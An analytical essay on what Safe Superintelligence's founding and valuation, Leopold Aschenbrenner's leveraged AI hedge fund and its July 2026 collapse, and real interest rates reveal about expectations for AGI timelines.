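Sutskever's refusal to sell to Meta may be better evidence of conviction than his founding of the company. Founding it took some of his time and meant giving up whatever else he might have done. By the summer of 2025, investors had just valued the company at $32 billion, and selling his stake would have made his fortune much safer. If he owned a fifth of the company (again an invented figure) and Meta had offered that price, he turned down $6.4 billion.

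Sutskever's refusal to sell Safe Superintelligence to Meta is evidence of his conviction about the company, but he could have refused even if he thought superintelligence was fifteen years away. He may have thought the company was worth more than Meta would pay, or wanted to keep control of the research. He may also not have trusted Meta with a superintelligence, or not wanted to work under someone else again.

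Gross had been chief executive of Safe Superintelligence and presumably knew as much as Sutskever about its progress, yet he left about a year after helping to found it. If staying is evidence that a founder expects superintelligence soon, leaving should be evidence that he doesn't, but Gross joined Meta's laboratory, which had the same goal and a much larger company behind it. That is a sensible move for someone with very short timelines. He could also have lost faith in Safe Superintelligence in particular, or Meta could have offered him a great deal of money. An outsider can infer something from the two men's choices about how each saw the company, but almost nothing about when either expected superintelligence.

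### The model rumoured for August 2026

Early in August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides had invested in Safe Superintelligence, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Later that month, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the model, but many people guessed it was Sutskever's, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

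The rumours soon became specific. One commentator, who admitted he was passing on unverified claims, said that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training has ended. When current models read a new document, their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, don't change. Globes reported that Safe Superintelligence had apparently found a way to update a model's weights while it reads. Globes also reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

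In October 2026, 28 months after Safe Superintelligence was founded, FutureSearch wrote that the company had still not released a model, product or paper. FutureSearch put the chance that the company would publicly release or announce anything during 2026 at 8%, down from 38% in August. It gave a 42% chance that the company would still have released or announced nothing by the end of 2028.

Baker's and Casado's firms had both invested in the company and would gain if others became excited about it. Neither man was necessarily making things up. Casado may have been talking about another company's model, and Baker may have repeated a plan that was later delayed. But outsiders shouldn't have relied much on their hints, even at the time.

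The lack of a released model isn't strong evidence against short timelines either. To protect their research from commercial pressure, the founders said from the start that they would release nothing until they had a superintelligence. That policy also removed the usual ways of checking whether the research is going well, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether the company is two years from its goal or twenty.

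### What a $32 billion price implies

Investors could buy shares in Safe Superintelligence at a $32 billion valuation without expecting it to succeed, though they may still be better evidence than Sutskever's own choices because they had to put a number on the company. Suppose it will eventually be worth either $1 trillion or nothing. An investor who buys at that valuation breaks even on average if the chance of $1 trillion is 32 / 1,000, or 3.2%, so he could want to buy even if he thought the company would almost certainly fail.

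This leaves out two things that raise the required chance. The company will probably issue more shares to pay for computers, so each existing share will be a smaller part of the whole. Investors also want a return for waiting. If today's shareholders end up with a fraction s of what they now own, and they want 20% a year over t years, the chance they need is

p = (32 × 1.2^t) / (1,000 × s).

The 20% return and the amount of dilution in the table are illustrations.

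| Years until the payoff | Chance needed with no dilution | Chance needed if dilution halves the holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 11% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 15 | 49% | 99% |

So the date matters more to investors than one would guess from the 3.2%. If dilution halved their stake, they would need to be almost certain that the company would be worth a trillion dollars to justify waiting fifteen years. This is a fair argument that investors who valued the company at $32 billion expected something good to happen within a decade or so.

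This supports the argument only weakly, however, because an investor who sees a 16% chance of the payoff in five years would pay the same price as one who sees a 40% chance in ten. The size of the payoff is also a guess. If a superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion, every figure in the table should be divided by ten, and even an investor who expects to wait fifteen years needs only about a 10% chance of the payoff.

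Investors could also profit without superintelligence. OpenAI passed a trillion dollars in valuation by selling products, and Safe Superintelligence could drop its rule and try to do the same. Investors may be able to sell their shares long before then. If the $32 billion valuation included the $2 billion of new money, the company's existing shares rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $30 billion in April 2025. Investors who bought in September had a sixfold gain on paper, though the company had neither superintelligence nor a product. Meta's approach suggests that a large company might pay a lot for the team alone.

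Confidence in Safe Superintelligence does not always come with short timelines. FutureSearch rates it the most credible challenger to the leading laboratories among the neolabs, the research companies that well-known researchers have recently founded after leaving larger ones. Yet it expects the company to have a model as good as the leaders' only around April 2031. Its median forecast for the company's reported valuation at the end of 2027 is still $32 billion, with an 80% interval from $31 billion to $110 billion, partly because the company might not disclose a new price, so a fall in its value could go unreported.

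Safe Superintelligence seems likely to have paid Sutskever fairly well even if superintelligence came late. He kept his OpenAI shares either way, investors covered the costs, and he could have tried to sell within a year. A founder with those terms would hardly need to expect superintelligence soon.

### Founders who expect something else

Other neolabs suggest that people without short timelines also start companies like Safe Superintelligence, which makes its founding weaker evidence of Sutskever's timeline. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs that researchers had founded over two years, with $23 billion raised between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code. Safe Superintelligence is more secretive than most, but having a lot of money and nothing to sell is fairly normal in this group.

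The counts vary widely. The investment firm Radical Ventures puts the total at more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni lists twelve laboratories with no product or revenue that had raised more than $29 billion, at a combined valuation of nearly $130 billion. His twelve had raised more than The Economist's 29, so the two lists must differ in what they include. These totals are too imprecise to support much of the argument, but together they indicate that investors have funded dozens of such companies.

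Yann LeCun's company is the most useful comparison. LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued for years that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He favours world models, which represent how objects and people behave in physical surroundings, and said in an October 2024 talk that getting them to work would take years, if not a decade. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Daily AI Bites' *The $18.8 Billion AI Brain Drain*. That comes to about $4.5 billion afterwards, close to the terms on which Sutskever raised his first billion. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs has also raised large sums for world models, according to Palazzolo and Hornstein's *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*.

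Investors will evidently pay a great deal to back a famous researcher with a plan more modest than superintelligence. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, says it wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement. When it was seeking its first big round, The Decoder noted that it had made no public commitment to superintelligence. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, more than twice the valuation of Sutskever's first round, and has since launched Tinker, a service for customising AI models.

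In early 2025 Reflection AI had much the same pitch as Safe Superintelligence, to build superintelligent systems directly without selling other products first. It had raised $130 million at a valuation of about $500 million, The Decoder reported, when Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion. Since the two companies had such similar goals, the 64-fold difference in valuation probably has more to do with who Sutskever is than with different views about when superintelligence will arrive.

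| Laboratory | Stated aim | Funding | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, first round | Superintelligence, with no earlier product | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2025 round | The same | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| Reflection AI | Superintelligence, with no earlier product | $130 million | About $500 million |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that extends human will and judgement | $2 billion | $12 billion |
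| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | About $4.5 billion |

Sutskever founded his company in June 2024, before most of the recent money for AI startups arrived. American AI startups raised a record $222 billion in 2025, according to Low (2026), who quotes the investor Pete Sonsini calling the venture-backed laboratory "a new thing". By April 2026, Ineffable Intelligence had raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in Europe's largest first round, Fortune (2026) reported. A researcher who doubted that AGI was near might have found it harder to get such terms in 2024, although Sutskever raised his first $1 billion within four months. Still, his decision is probably a little more informative about his expectations than the same decision would be now.

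A survey of all the founders' timelines would make the comparison much better. Suppose 100 leading researchers expect AGI within five years and 100 don't. If 20 of the 29 neolabs came from the first group and 9 from the second, believers would be about 2.2 times as likely to found one, so founding one would be some evidence that the founder expects AGI within five years. If insiders are as unreliable as those in the earlier example, that evidence should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of early AGI from 30% to about 33%. A 15 to 14 split should barely change the estimate.

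Sutskever's statements about his research make it even harder to infer from his decision that he expected superintelligence soon. Nolan reports that he described the new company as the result of finding "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on". In late 2024 he predicted "peak data", meaning that the supply of training data would stop growing, and said that the field needed to return to discovery. A year later, according to 凤凰网, he told an interviewer that more data and computing power would still bring progress but probably not another leap like the last decade's. He eventually gave a wide range of dates for superintelligence.

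Sutskever and LeCun both started companies because they thought the field was missing something important, and a missing discovery could take two years or twenty. Someone who expected bigger versions of the existing models to become superintelligent by 2027 would have had a good reason to stay at a company with the biggest computers, which a new company with a billion dollars didn't have in 2024. Sutskever may still have thought that his new approach would work quickly.

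## What did Aschenbrenner's fund stake on AGI, and what happened to it?

Unlike Safe Superintelligence, Aschenbrenner's hedge fund has results that outsiders can measure. It bet that most investors were underestimating how much AI companies would spend and earn. An investor who joined at the start had about sixteen times their original investment by the end of June 2026. They lost two-thirds of that in July, when AI stocks fell and the fund's lenders wanted their money back. In September they still had almost six times what they had put in. Most of these figures come from investor letters that journalists obtained, not from audited accounts.

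### From an essay to a portfolio

A hedge fund is a private investment fund, usually open only to institutions and wealthy people, that can borrow money and bet on prices falling as well as rising. One investor asked Aschenbrenner why he was starting a hedge fund instead of a venture capital fund. He answered that AGI would affect the economy so much that he needed the world's most liquid markets to profit from it fully, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x."

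He seems to have planned an investment firm before he published the essay. According to kiankyars (2026), whose *situational awareness lp* reconstructs the fund's history from public records, a company register dates the firm's legal entity to 6 May 2024, four weeks before the essay came out. *Inside the meltdown of an AI wunderkind's high-flying hedge fund*, a New York Times report reprinted in Business Standard, says instead that he started the fund because strangers who had read the essay offered him money. Those offers may well have encouraged him, even if he already had a firm in mind.

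Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay that AI laboratories would need several times more computing power every year. Whichever laboratory won would have to buy chips, memory, buildings and electricity, so the fund bought shares in the suppliers. At the end of 2024 it held $254.8 million of shares in six American companies, including three electricity producers. A year later its largest shareholding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. It also had large positions in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, and in several bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the power connections that AI data centres need.

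The fund made some of its best investments in memory chips. It bought shares in the South Korean company SK Hynix in late 2024, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The share price later rose sixteenfold, from about 180,000 won to 2.9 million. The fund also invested in the memory makers Kioxia and Sandisk.

The fund's short positions, which gain when a price falls, were mostly in companies whose work Aschenbrenner expected AI to take over. These included Adobe, Salesforce and Workday, which sell software, and Cognizant, which does IT work for other companies. The fund also bought put options, which pay out when a share falls below a set price. In a May 2026 filing, it reported holding $8.46 billion of them at the end of March, mostly against AI chip companies, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026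 13F* (2026). That figure is the value of the shares the options covered, so the fund would have paid far less for the options themselves.

These filings also list an option under the name of the company whose shares it covers, which makes them easy to misread. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* (2026) counted the memory maker Micron among the shares Aschenbrenner had bought heavily, but he later told investors that he had been betting against it. The filings leave out foreign shares and private companies.

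The fund's largest private holding was in Anthropic. The fund invested in February 2025, when the company was valued at $61.5 billion, and by June 2026 the stake made up about a fifth of the portfolio, Hedgeweek reported. This was a bet on one laboratory, whereas the fund's supplier holdings and software shorts depended on how the whole industry developed.

### Whose money was at risk?

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former roommate, told Goldman that his friend was putting his money where his mouth was, but most of the fund's money belonged to other people. The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The minimum investment was $5 million, and by March 2026 the main fund had raised about $1.76 billion from 93 investors.

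A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had "almost all of his net worth" in the fund. In a March 2026 filing, the firm reported that it and people connected with it owned about 4%. Both statements can be true, because a small part of the fund would still be a fortune for someone in his mid-twenties. Aschenbrenner later wrote that the fund was worth a little over $4 billion after debts in January, which would make 4% worth about $170 million, shared with colleagues. He had previously worked only for a charitable fund and for OpenAI, so much of his share probably came from the fund's own gains and fees.

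Aschenbrenner may have made a more definite sacrifice when he left OpenAI. Valyu reports that he turned down about $1 million in equity because he would have had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. If so, he gave up the equity to stay free to speak about OpenAI, a choice that has little to do with when he expected AGI.

Aschenbrenner owns between 50% and 75% of the management firm, which earns the fund's fees. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who became its director of research, owns between 25% and 50%. The firm charges a percentage of assets plus a share of profits, according to FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP*, which gives no rates.

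A fund manager who takes a share of the profits gets a larger share of the gains than of the losses. Suppose a manager puts $4 million into a fund, outside investors put in $96 million, and his only fee is 20% of their profits. He then makes one bet that will either gain or lose 50%.

| | If the bet gains 50% | If it loses 50% | Chance of winning needed to break even on average |
|---|---|---|---|
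| Manager | +$11.6 million | −$2 million | 15% |
| Outside investors | +$38.4 million | −$48 million | 56% |

If the bet wins, the manager makes $2 million on his own money and collects a fee of $9.6 million, which is 20% of the investors' $48 million profit. If it loses, he loses $2 million but doesn't have to share the investors' losses. So he can expect to profit from a bet with a 20% chance of winning, even though it would be a terrible bet for his investors. An outsider who sees him make the bet can infer only that he thinks it has at least a 15% chance of winning.

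In practice managers have more to lose than this. Many funds have to make up earlier losses before they can charge another performance fee, and a manager who does badly may never raise money again. Someone with nearly all his wealth in the fund could also care more about losing half of it than the averages suggest. But managers usually collect the fee once a year and keep it if they lose money later. If Aschenbrenner's firm did this, it kept its 2025 fee whatever happened the following July.

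Investors also agreed to leave their money in the fund "for years", according to TBPN Digest (2025), which doesn't give the exact term. A lock-up like that keeps nervous investors from withdrawing early, but it doesn't stop banks from calling in their loans.

### The returns

The first investors put in money on 1 November 2024. Goldman reported a gain of 47% after fees for the first half of 2025, and *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German investment site, gives 193% for all of 2025. Aschenbrenner reported 439% for the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, which cites the Financial Times.

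The fund lost 67% in July, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026). The Journal later saw the fund's third-quarter letter, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) repeats its figures.

| Period | Return | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | +47% | Goldman |
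| All of 2025 | +193% | *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* |
| January to May 2026 | About +270% | Hedgeweek, citing the Wall Street Journal |
| First half of 2026 | +439% | The Decoder, citing the Financial Times |
| July 2026 | −67% | Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −65% | Hedgeweek, citing the Wall Street Journal |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% | Hedgeweek, citing the Wall Street Journal |

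The fund's 2026 figures are consistent. An investor with $100 in the fund in January had $539 at the end of June. After a 65% loss in the third quarter, he had about $189, or 89% more than in January. The fund was down 67% for the quarter at the end of July and 65% at the end of September, so it must have gained about 6% over August and September.

Investors' returns depended mostly on when they invested. By the end of June 2026, the fund had returned 1,551% since its launch, according to Financial Express (2026), so $100 invested in November 2024 had grown to $1,651. By the end of September, it was worth about $580. Someone who invested $100 at the start of June had about $51 left by then, and someone who waited until July had $35. Newspapers praised the fund's record in June, which may have persuaded some people to invest shortly before they lost half their money or more.

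### The July collapse

Aschenbrenner explained the collapse in a 167-page letter to investors in November. *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile commentary that Freedom Bunker reprinted from the financial blog ZeroHedge, quotes the letter at length. For every $100 of capital at the start of July, the fund had $160 in long positions, which gain when prices rise, and $100 in short ones.

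If all the shares had fallen by 30%, the fund would have lost $48 on its longs and made $30 on its shorts. The shorts would have limited the loss to $18, as a hedge should. But if the longs had fallen by 40% while the shorts rose by 10%, the fund would have lost $64 on the longs and $10 on the shorts, or $74 in all. July was closer to this second case.

The fund had shorted Micron while owning other memory companies. Micron fell by about 30%, but SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55% to 65%. The software and outsourcing companies that the fund had bet against rose by 30% to 50%, and most of its put options covered the shares that fell least. The software shorts gave little protection against investors losing faith in AI, and they made the fund's bet on AI larger. If investors doubt that AI will change the economy soon, they will probably sell AI's suppliers and buy back the companies it was supposed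 to replace.

By 22 July the fund was down 31% for the month, before fees. In the last week of July, Goldman Sachs demanded repayment or more collateral, as a bank that lends against shares can do when their price falls, according to Business Standard. Over the next 30 hours, the fund tried to sell about $20 billion of stocks. Roytburg writes that Aschenbrenner also approached the venture capital firms Sequoia and Greenoaks about buying private stakes from the fund, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but that deal was not completed.

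Early on 30 July, Aschenbrenner agreed to sell a large block of the portfolio. He didn't name the buyer in his November letter, but several newspapers reported it was Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel, and the Wall Street Journal put the price at more than 10% below the market. Some of the shares rose by 20% or more that day.

Reports differ on how much Aschenbrenner sold. Several outlets reported that Citadel bought all the fund's publicly traded shares. According to the November letter, the sale closed every short position but covered only half of the public long positions. The letter's account fits better with what he wrote to investors on the day of the sale. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* reported that he described a remaining public portfolio of shares and options, all fully paid for. Mint puts the sale at about $16 billion, and Business Standard puts it at $20 billion.

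Aschenbrenner took full responsibility. He wrote in November that the sharp fall in AI stocks should have hurt the fund badly but never put it at risk, and he called that risk "a failure in how I built it." He also compared what happened in July to a bank run. Other traders knew which shares he owned and bet against them, expecting that he would be forced to sell, and each sale pushed prices down further.

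By his own estimate, the fund would have lost at least 50% even without these mistakes. It lost 67%, so borrowing and forced selling explain a good part of the loss, but probably less than half. The rest came from owning shares that fell very far.

He also wrote that the sell-off had no fundamental trigger and, in his model, was worse than the worst weeks of the dot-com crash. Freedom Bunker disputes that nobody could have foreseen it, because the cost of borrowing to buy AI shares had been climbing since mid-June, a sign that many funds were making the same bet with borrowed money.

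Other critics thought Aschenbrenner had bet too much. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that "you never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, provided the bettor knows the true odds. A bettor who uses it but overrates his chances will bet too much, so many professionals bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Aschenbrenner had told investors that the fund would set "no limits" on its borrowing or on how concentrated its investments could be. A wealthy New York investor recalled asking him what he would do if AI disappointed and getting no detailed answer.

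### How large was the fund, and how much had it borrowed?

Accounts of the fund's starting capital differ. Aschenbrenner puts it at a little over $100 million in November 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, gives about $225 million, and Barchart (2026) gives "a few hundred million dollars". These figures may be for different dates, because by the end of December the fund owned $254.8 million of American shares, far more than $100 million would buy without borrowing. It probably opened with just over $100 million and raised the rest within weeks or months.

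Reports disagree about the fund's peak size. Business Standard reported that it had about $30 billion at the start of July, Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* gives $40 billion, and CNBC reported $45 billion, the figure most outlets repeated. One problem is that some totals include assets bought with borrowed money and others don't. In March 2026, for example, the firm reported $9.3 billion in gross assets to regulators, more than double the value after debts that Aschenbrenner later gave for the fund at the start of the year.

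The best estimate of investors' own money in the fund before the 67% loss looks like $30 billion. The fund had more than $20 billion at the end of May and gained about 46% in June, which gives at least $29 billion. Newspapers reported that $8 billion to $10 billion was left after the loss, which implies that the fund had between $24 billion and $30 billion before it. If the fund had $28 billion of capital and long positions worth 1.6 times as much, it would have owned about $45 billion of assets, which could explain CNBC's figure. The German article also describes the $45 billion as including loans.

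Freedom Bunker, however, takes the letter to mean that the fund's value after debts grew almost tenfold in six months, to about $40 billion. From that level, a 67% loss would have left roughly $13 billion, more than the newspapers reported. But the remaining private stakes are hard to value, so $40 billion is still possible.

Press reports put the fund's leverage at three to four times its capital. The letter gives long positions of 1.6 times capital and short positions equal to capital at the start of July, or 2.6 times in total. The fund can't have held long positions worth four times its capital throughout the month, because a 25% fall would have wiped it out, and many of its shares fell further than that. But the press reports and the letter may describe different dates. Suppose the fund began July with $100 of capital, $160 of longs and $100 of shorts, and sold nothing. If the longs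 had fallen to $139 and the shorts had grown to $110 by 22 July, the fund would have lost $31. Its positions would then total $249 on $69 of capital, or 3.6 times, without any new borrowing.

### October and November

Aschenbrenner was investing again within about a week of the sale, this time without borrowing or shorting. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the fund's largest disclosed holding at the end of September was over $440 million of shares in SharonAI, a little-known Australian company that rents out computing power. The fund also held smaller stakes in bitcoin miners, as well as call options, which pay out when a share rises above a set price, on Nebius, Sandisk and others.

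AI stocks then fell again. SharonAI lost 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November, while Nebius lost 35% in October. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $275 million on them. Even if the $315 million of call options it bought in September also became worthless, the two losses would total about 6% of a fund worth $10 billion.

American filings don't show how the fund did overall, partly because they omit its foreign memory shares. Its Anthropic stake also did well. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026), Aschenbrenner wrote that the stake was worth 14.8 times what he had paid, based on the $83 share price at Anthropic's November stock market listing, and the shares closed at $91.88 on 27 November. The returns in his letter stop at the end of September.

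Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund's opportunities now had the highest potential return in its history. Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that Aschenbrenner is looking for a chief risk officer and expects to borrow and sell short again eventually, though less than before. He has also discussed a relaunch with banks and investors.

### Conflicts of interest

On 24 July, six days before the sale, Aschenbrenner invited investors to add money on 1 August. He called it "a particularly good time to add funds", according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). By his own later account, the fund had already lost 31% that month. Money that entered on 1 August would normally have missed July's losses and earned the 6% that followed, although Freedom Bunker suggests that anyone who accepted was caught in the forced sale. The conflict of interest is still serious,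 because a fund under pressure from its lenders badly needs new cash, and its manager was encouraging investors to provide it.

Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They married at the start of August 2026, and the fund had owned Anthropic shares since early 2025. Aschenbrenner wrote in the November letter that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that the fund's trades in Anthropic shares now need advance approval. He also disclosed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, had been asking questions about July, which isn't evidence that anyone broke the rules. Advance approval could stop an improper trade, but Aschenbrenner would still have family and financial reasons to want Anthropic to succeed.

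The fund also arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix, Hindustan Times reported, citing the letter. It has owned shares in both companies.

Aschenbrenner can profit when investors believe him. His November letter recommended companies that sell computing power, and SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% after it circulated. If the fund still had all its SharonAI shares and they were worth about $165 million beforehand, the rise added around $80 million. Investors call it "talking one's book" when someone publicly argues for a view that would raise the value of what they already own. But he wrote the letter for his own investors, who would expect him to discuss their holdings, and he may have believed every word. T1 Energy's shares had also jumped by over 20% in one day in May after a filing showed that the fund owned some. The same attention hurt him in July, when rivals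 knew what he would have to sell.

Gross, one of the fund's first backers, co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever. Sequoia and Greenoaks, which Aschenbrenner asked to buy private stakes in July, had both invested in that company. Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team that Sutskever helped lead, and Valyu notes that he dedicated the essay to Sutskever. None of this is improper, but a reader who treats the money behind the two ventures as separate votes for short timelines would count some of the same people twice.

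## Can investment returns show whether an AGI timeline is right?

Aschenbrenner's fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 67% in July. Neither result is good evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027, because a fund that bets on AI can make or lose large sums whenever AGI arrives. Some economists have looked instead at interest rates on government bonds, which should move if investors expect AI to change the whole economy, but those rates are also hard to interpret.

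### What has to go right

Even if AGI arrives when an investor expects, he needs four more things to make money from it. The companies he owns must capture the value that AI creates. Other investors must have underestimated that value when he bought, or he will have paid full price. They have to notice their mistake while he still owns the shares, and his fund has to survive until they do. If he loses money, his timeline was wrong or at least one of the other four conditions wasn't met, but the loss doesn't show which. If he makes money, he may have been right about all of them, or the shares may have risen for some other reason.

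The gains of early 2026 are mainly evidence of what other investors had missed. Hindustan Times reported that Aschenbrenner was convinced memory prices would keep rising when the market expected a crash, and his memory shares did extremely well. But AI companies need more memory whenever more people use chatbots and coding tools, and that demand could grow for years without AGI. The companies may also be buying chips because they expect AGI, and they could be wrong.

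The gains should change a reader's estimate only a little, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the shares of AI suppliers had a 60% chance of soaring by mid-2026 if AGI is coming by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who gave AGI by 2027 a 30% chance should now give it 39%. If a crash like July's then had a 15% chance if AGI is coming by that date and a 20% chance if it isn't, the reader should go back down to about 33%. The sixfold rise in Safe Superintelligence's valuation deserves at least as much caution, since the company had nothing to sell.

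July's loss is mostly evidence about timing and survival. Aschenbrenner and his critics blamed borrowed money and crowded trades, which have nothing to do with AI's capabilities. The loss may also mean that AI shares had become too expensive. FT Alphaville's *This is nuts. When's the crash?* quotes a Goldman Sachs client note warning that investors needed more optimistic assumptions than before to justify the shares' price. Aschenbrenner could have been right in 2024 that almost nobody was pricing in AI and still have been wrong to bet on it as heavily two years later.

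AI could also advance as fast as he expects without enriching the companies he has invested in. For example, Google or OpenAI might compete away Anthropic's profits. Hindustan Times reports that bondholders increasingly doubt that the former bitcoin miners' long-term contracts with AI laboratories will pay off.

Share prices can even move the wrong way. In the autumn, an Anthropic researcher announced that he had used the company's model, Claude, to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's shares fell. In February, software shares dropped after Citrini Research published a blog post imagining that AI would push unemployment above 10% by 2028, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). An investor who had bet against software shares would have made money that week because of a hypothetical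 scenario.

### The effect of borrowing

Two investors can hold the same view of AI and face the same prices but get very different results. Suppose each has $100. One buys $100 of AI shares. The other holds $160 of AI shares and is short $100 of software shares, the same proportions as Aschenbrenner's fund at the start of July. The AI shares then fall by 30%, the software shares rise by 20%, and a few months later every price returns to where it started.

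| | No borrowing | $160 long, $100 short |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the AI shares | −$30 | −$48 |
| Result on the short positions | None | −$20 |
| Money left at the bottom | $70 | $32 |
| After the recovery, if he held on | $100 | $100 |
| After the recovery, if he closed everything at the bottom and put what was left into AI shares | $100 | $46 |

The second investor loses 68% of his capital, although no forecast about AI has failed. If he can hold his positions until prices recover, he gets all of it back. But at the low point he has $112 of longs and $120 of shorts on $32 of capital, and another 10% fall in the AI shares would cost him about a third of what is left. Few lenders would let him keep the positions open. If they force him to close them, he ends up with less than half his original money, while the first investor recovers all of his.

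Borrowing magnifies gains in the same way. If the AI shares had risen by 30% and the software shares had fallen by 20%, the second investor would have made 68% and the first only 30%, though the evidence about AI would have been the same. A gain of 439% may therefore reflect how much the fund had at stake more than how good its forecast was.

John Maynard Keynes wrote that investing on genuine long-term expectations was riskier than guessing how the crowd would behave. Aschenbrenner's thesis would take years to play out, but his lenders could demand their money back within days.

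Aschenbrenner's predictions about companies are easier to check than his returns. He thinks Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current sales multiplied up to a full year, could reach $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or $420 billion if governments heavily restrict AI. Analysts expect $130 billion for the whole of 2027, according to IBTimes UK, which points out that the figures measure different things. If the annualised rate grows by the same percentage every month from today's level of about $80 billion, his two figures imply about $410 billion and $205 billion of revenue during 2027, both well above the analysts' forecast.

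If Anthropic earns $400 billion in 2027, Aschenbrenner will have been right about something most analysts missed, whatever happens to his fund. But that wouldn't establish that AGI had arrived, because the company might just have sold many useful tools.

### What AGI should do to interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed a test that doesn't require picking the right companies. They argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be very high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up.

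The simplest version is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, and g is how fast people expect their consumption to grow each year. ρ (rho) measures how much they prefer consuming now to consuming later. σ (sigma), the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, measures how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another when interest rates change. If σ is low, people want a steady standard of living, so only a very high rate will make them save when they expect to be rich later.

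With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well by growth of at least 30% a year, which would give a rate of at least 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. At 30% growth, the rate would be 7% with σ at 0.2 and 61% with σ at 2.

| Expected growth | Real rate if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
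|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

Investors who expect AGI to kill everyone should push rates up, as should those who expect it to go very well, because savings are useless to people who won't be alive to spend them. The risk of extinction is part of ρ in the equation, so a 5% chance of extinction each year would add about five percentage points to rates.

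The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner comes from individuals. In the forum post where they first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. They also cite a Huntington's disease study that found people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. It is harder to test whether a whole economy would respond the same way to a shared risk.

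They think shares are a worse guide than bonds because AGI could push share prices up or down. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $74 today at a real interest rate of 3%, but only $35 at 11%. If rates rose that much, a company's future profits would have to more than double for its shares to keep their value. An investor could therefore be right about AGI and about which companies would benefit, and still lose money because interest rates rose.

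### Real rates in 2026

At the end of 2022, the American government was paying 1.6% above inflation on ten-year bonds. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

The ten-year rate has risen a lot since then. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, put it at 2.78% on 23 November 2026, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier. The thirty-year rate was 3.19%. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reported that buyers of ten-year inflation-linked bonds had received 2.903% at an auction four days earlier, the highest rate at any such auction since July 2002.

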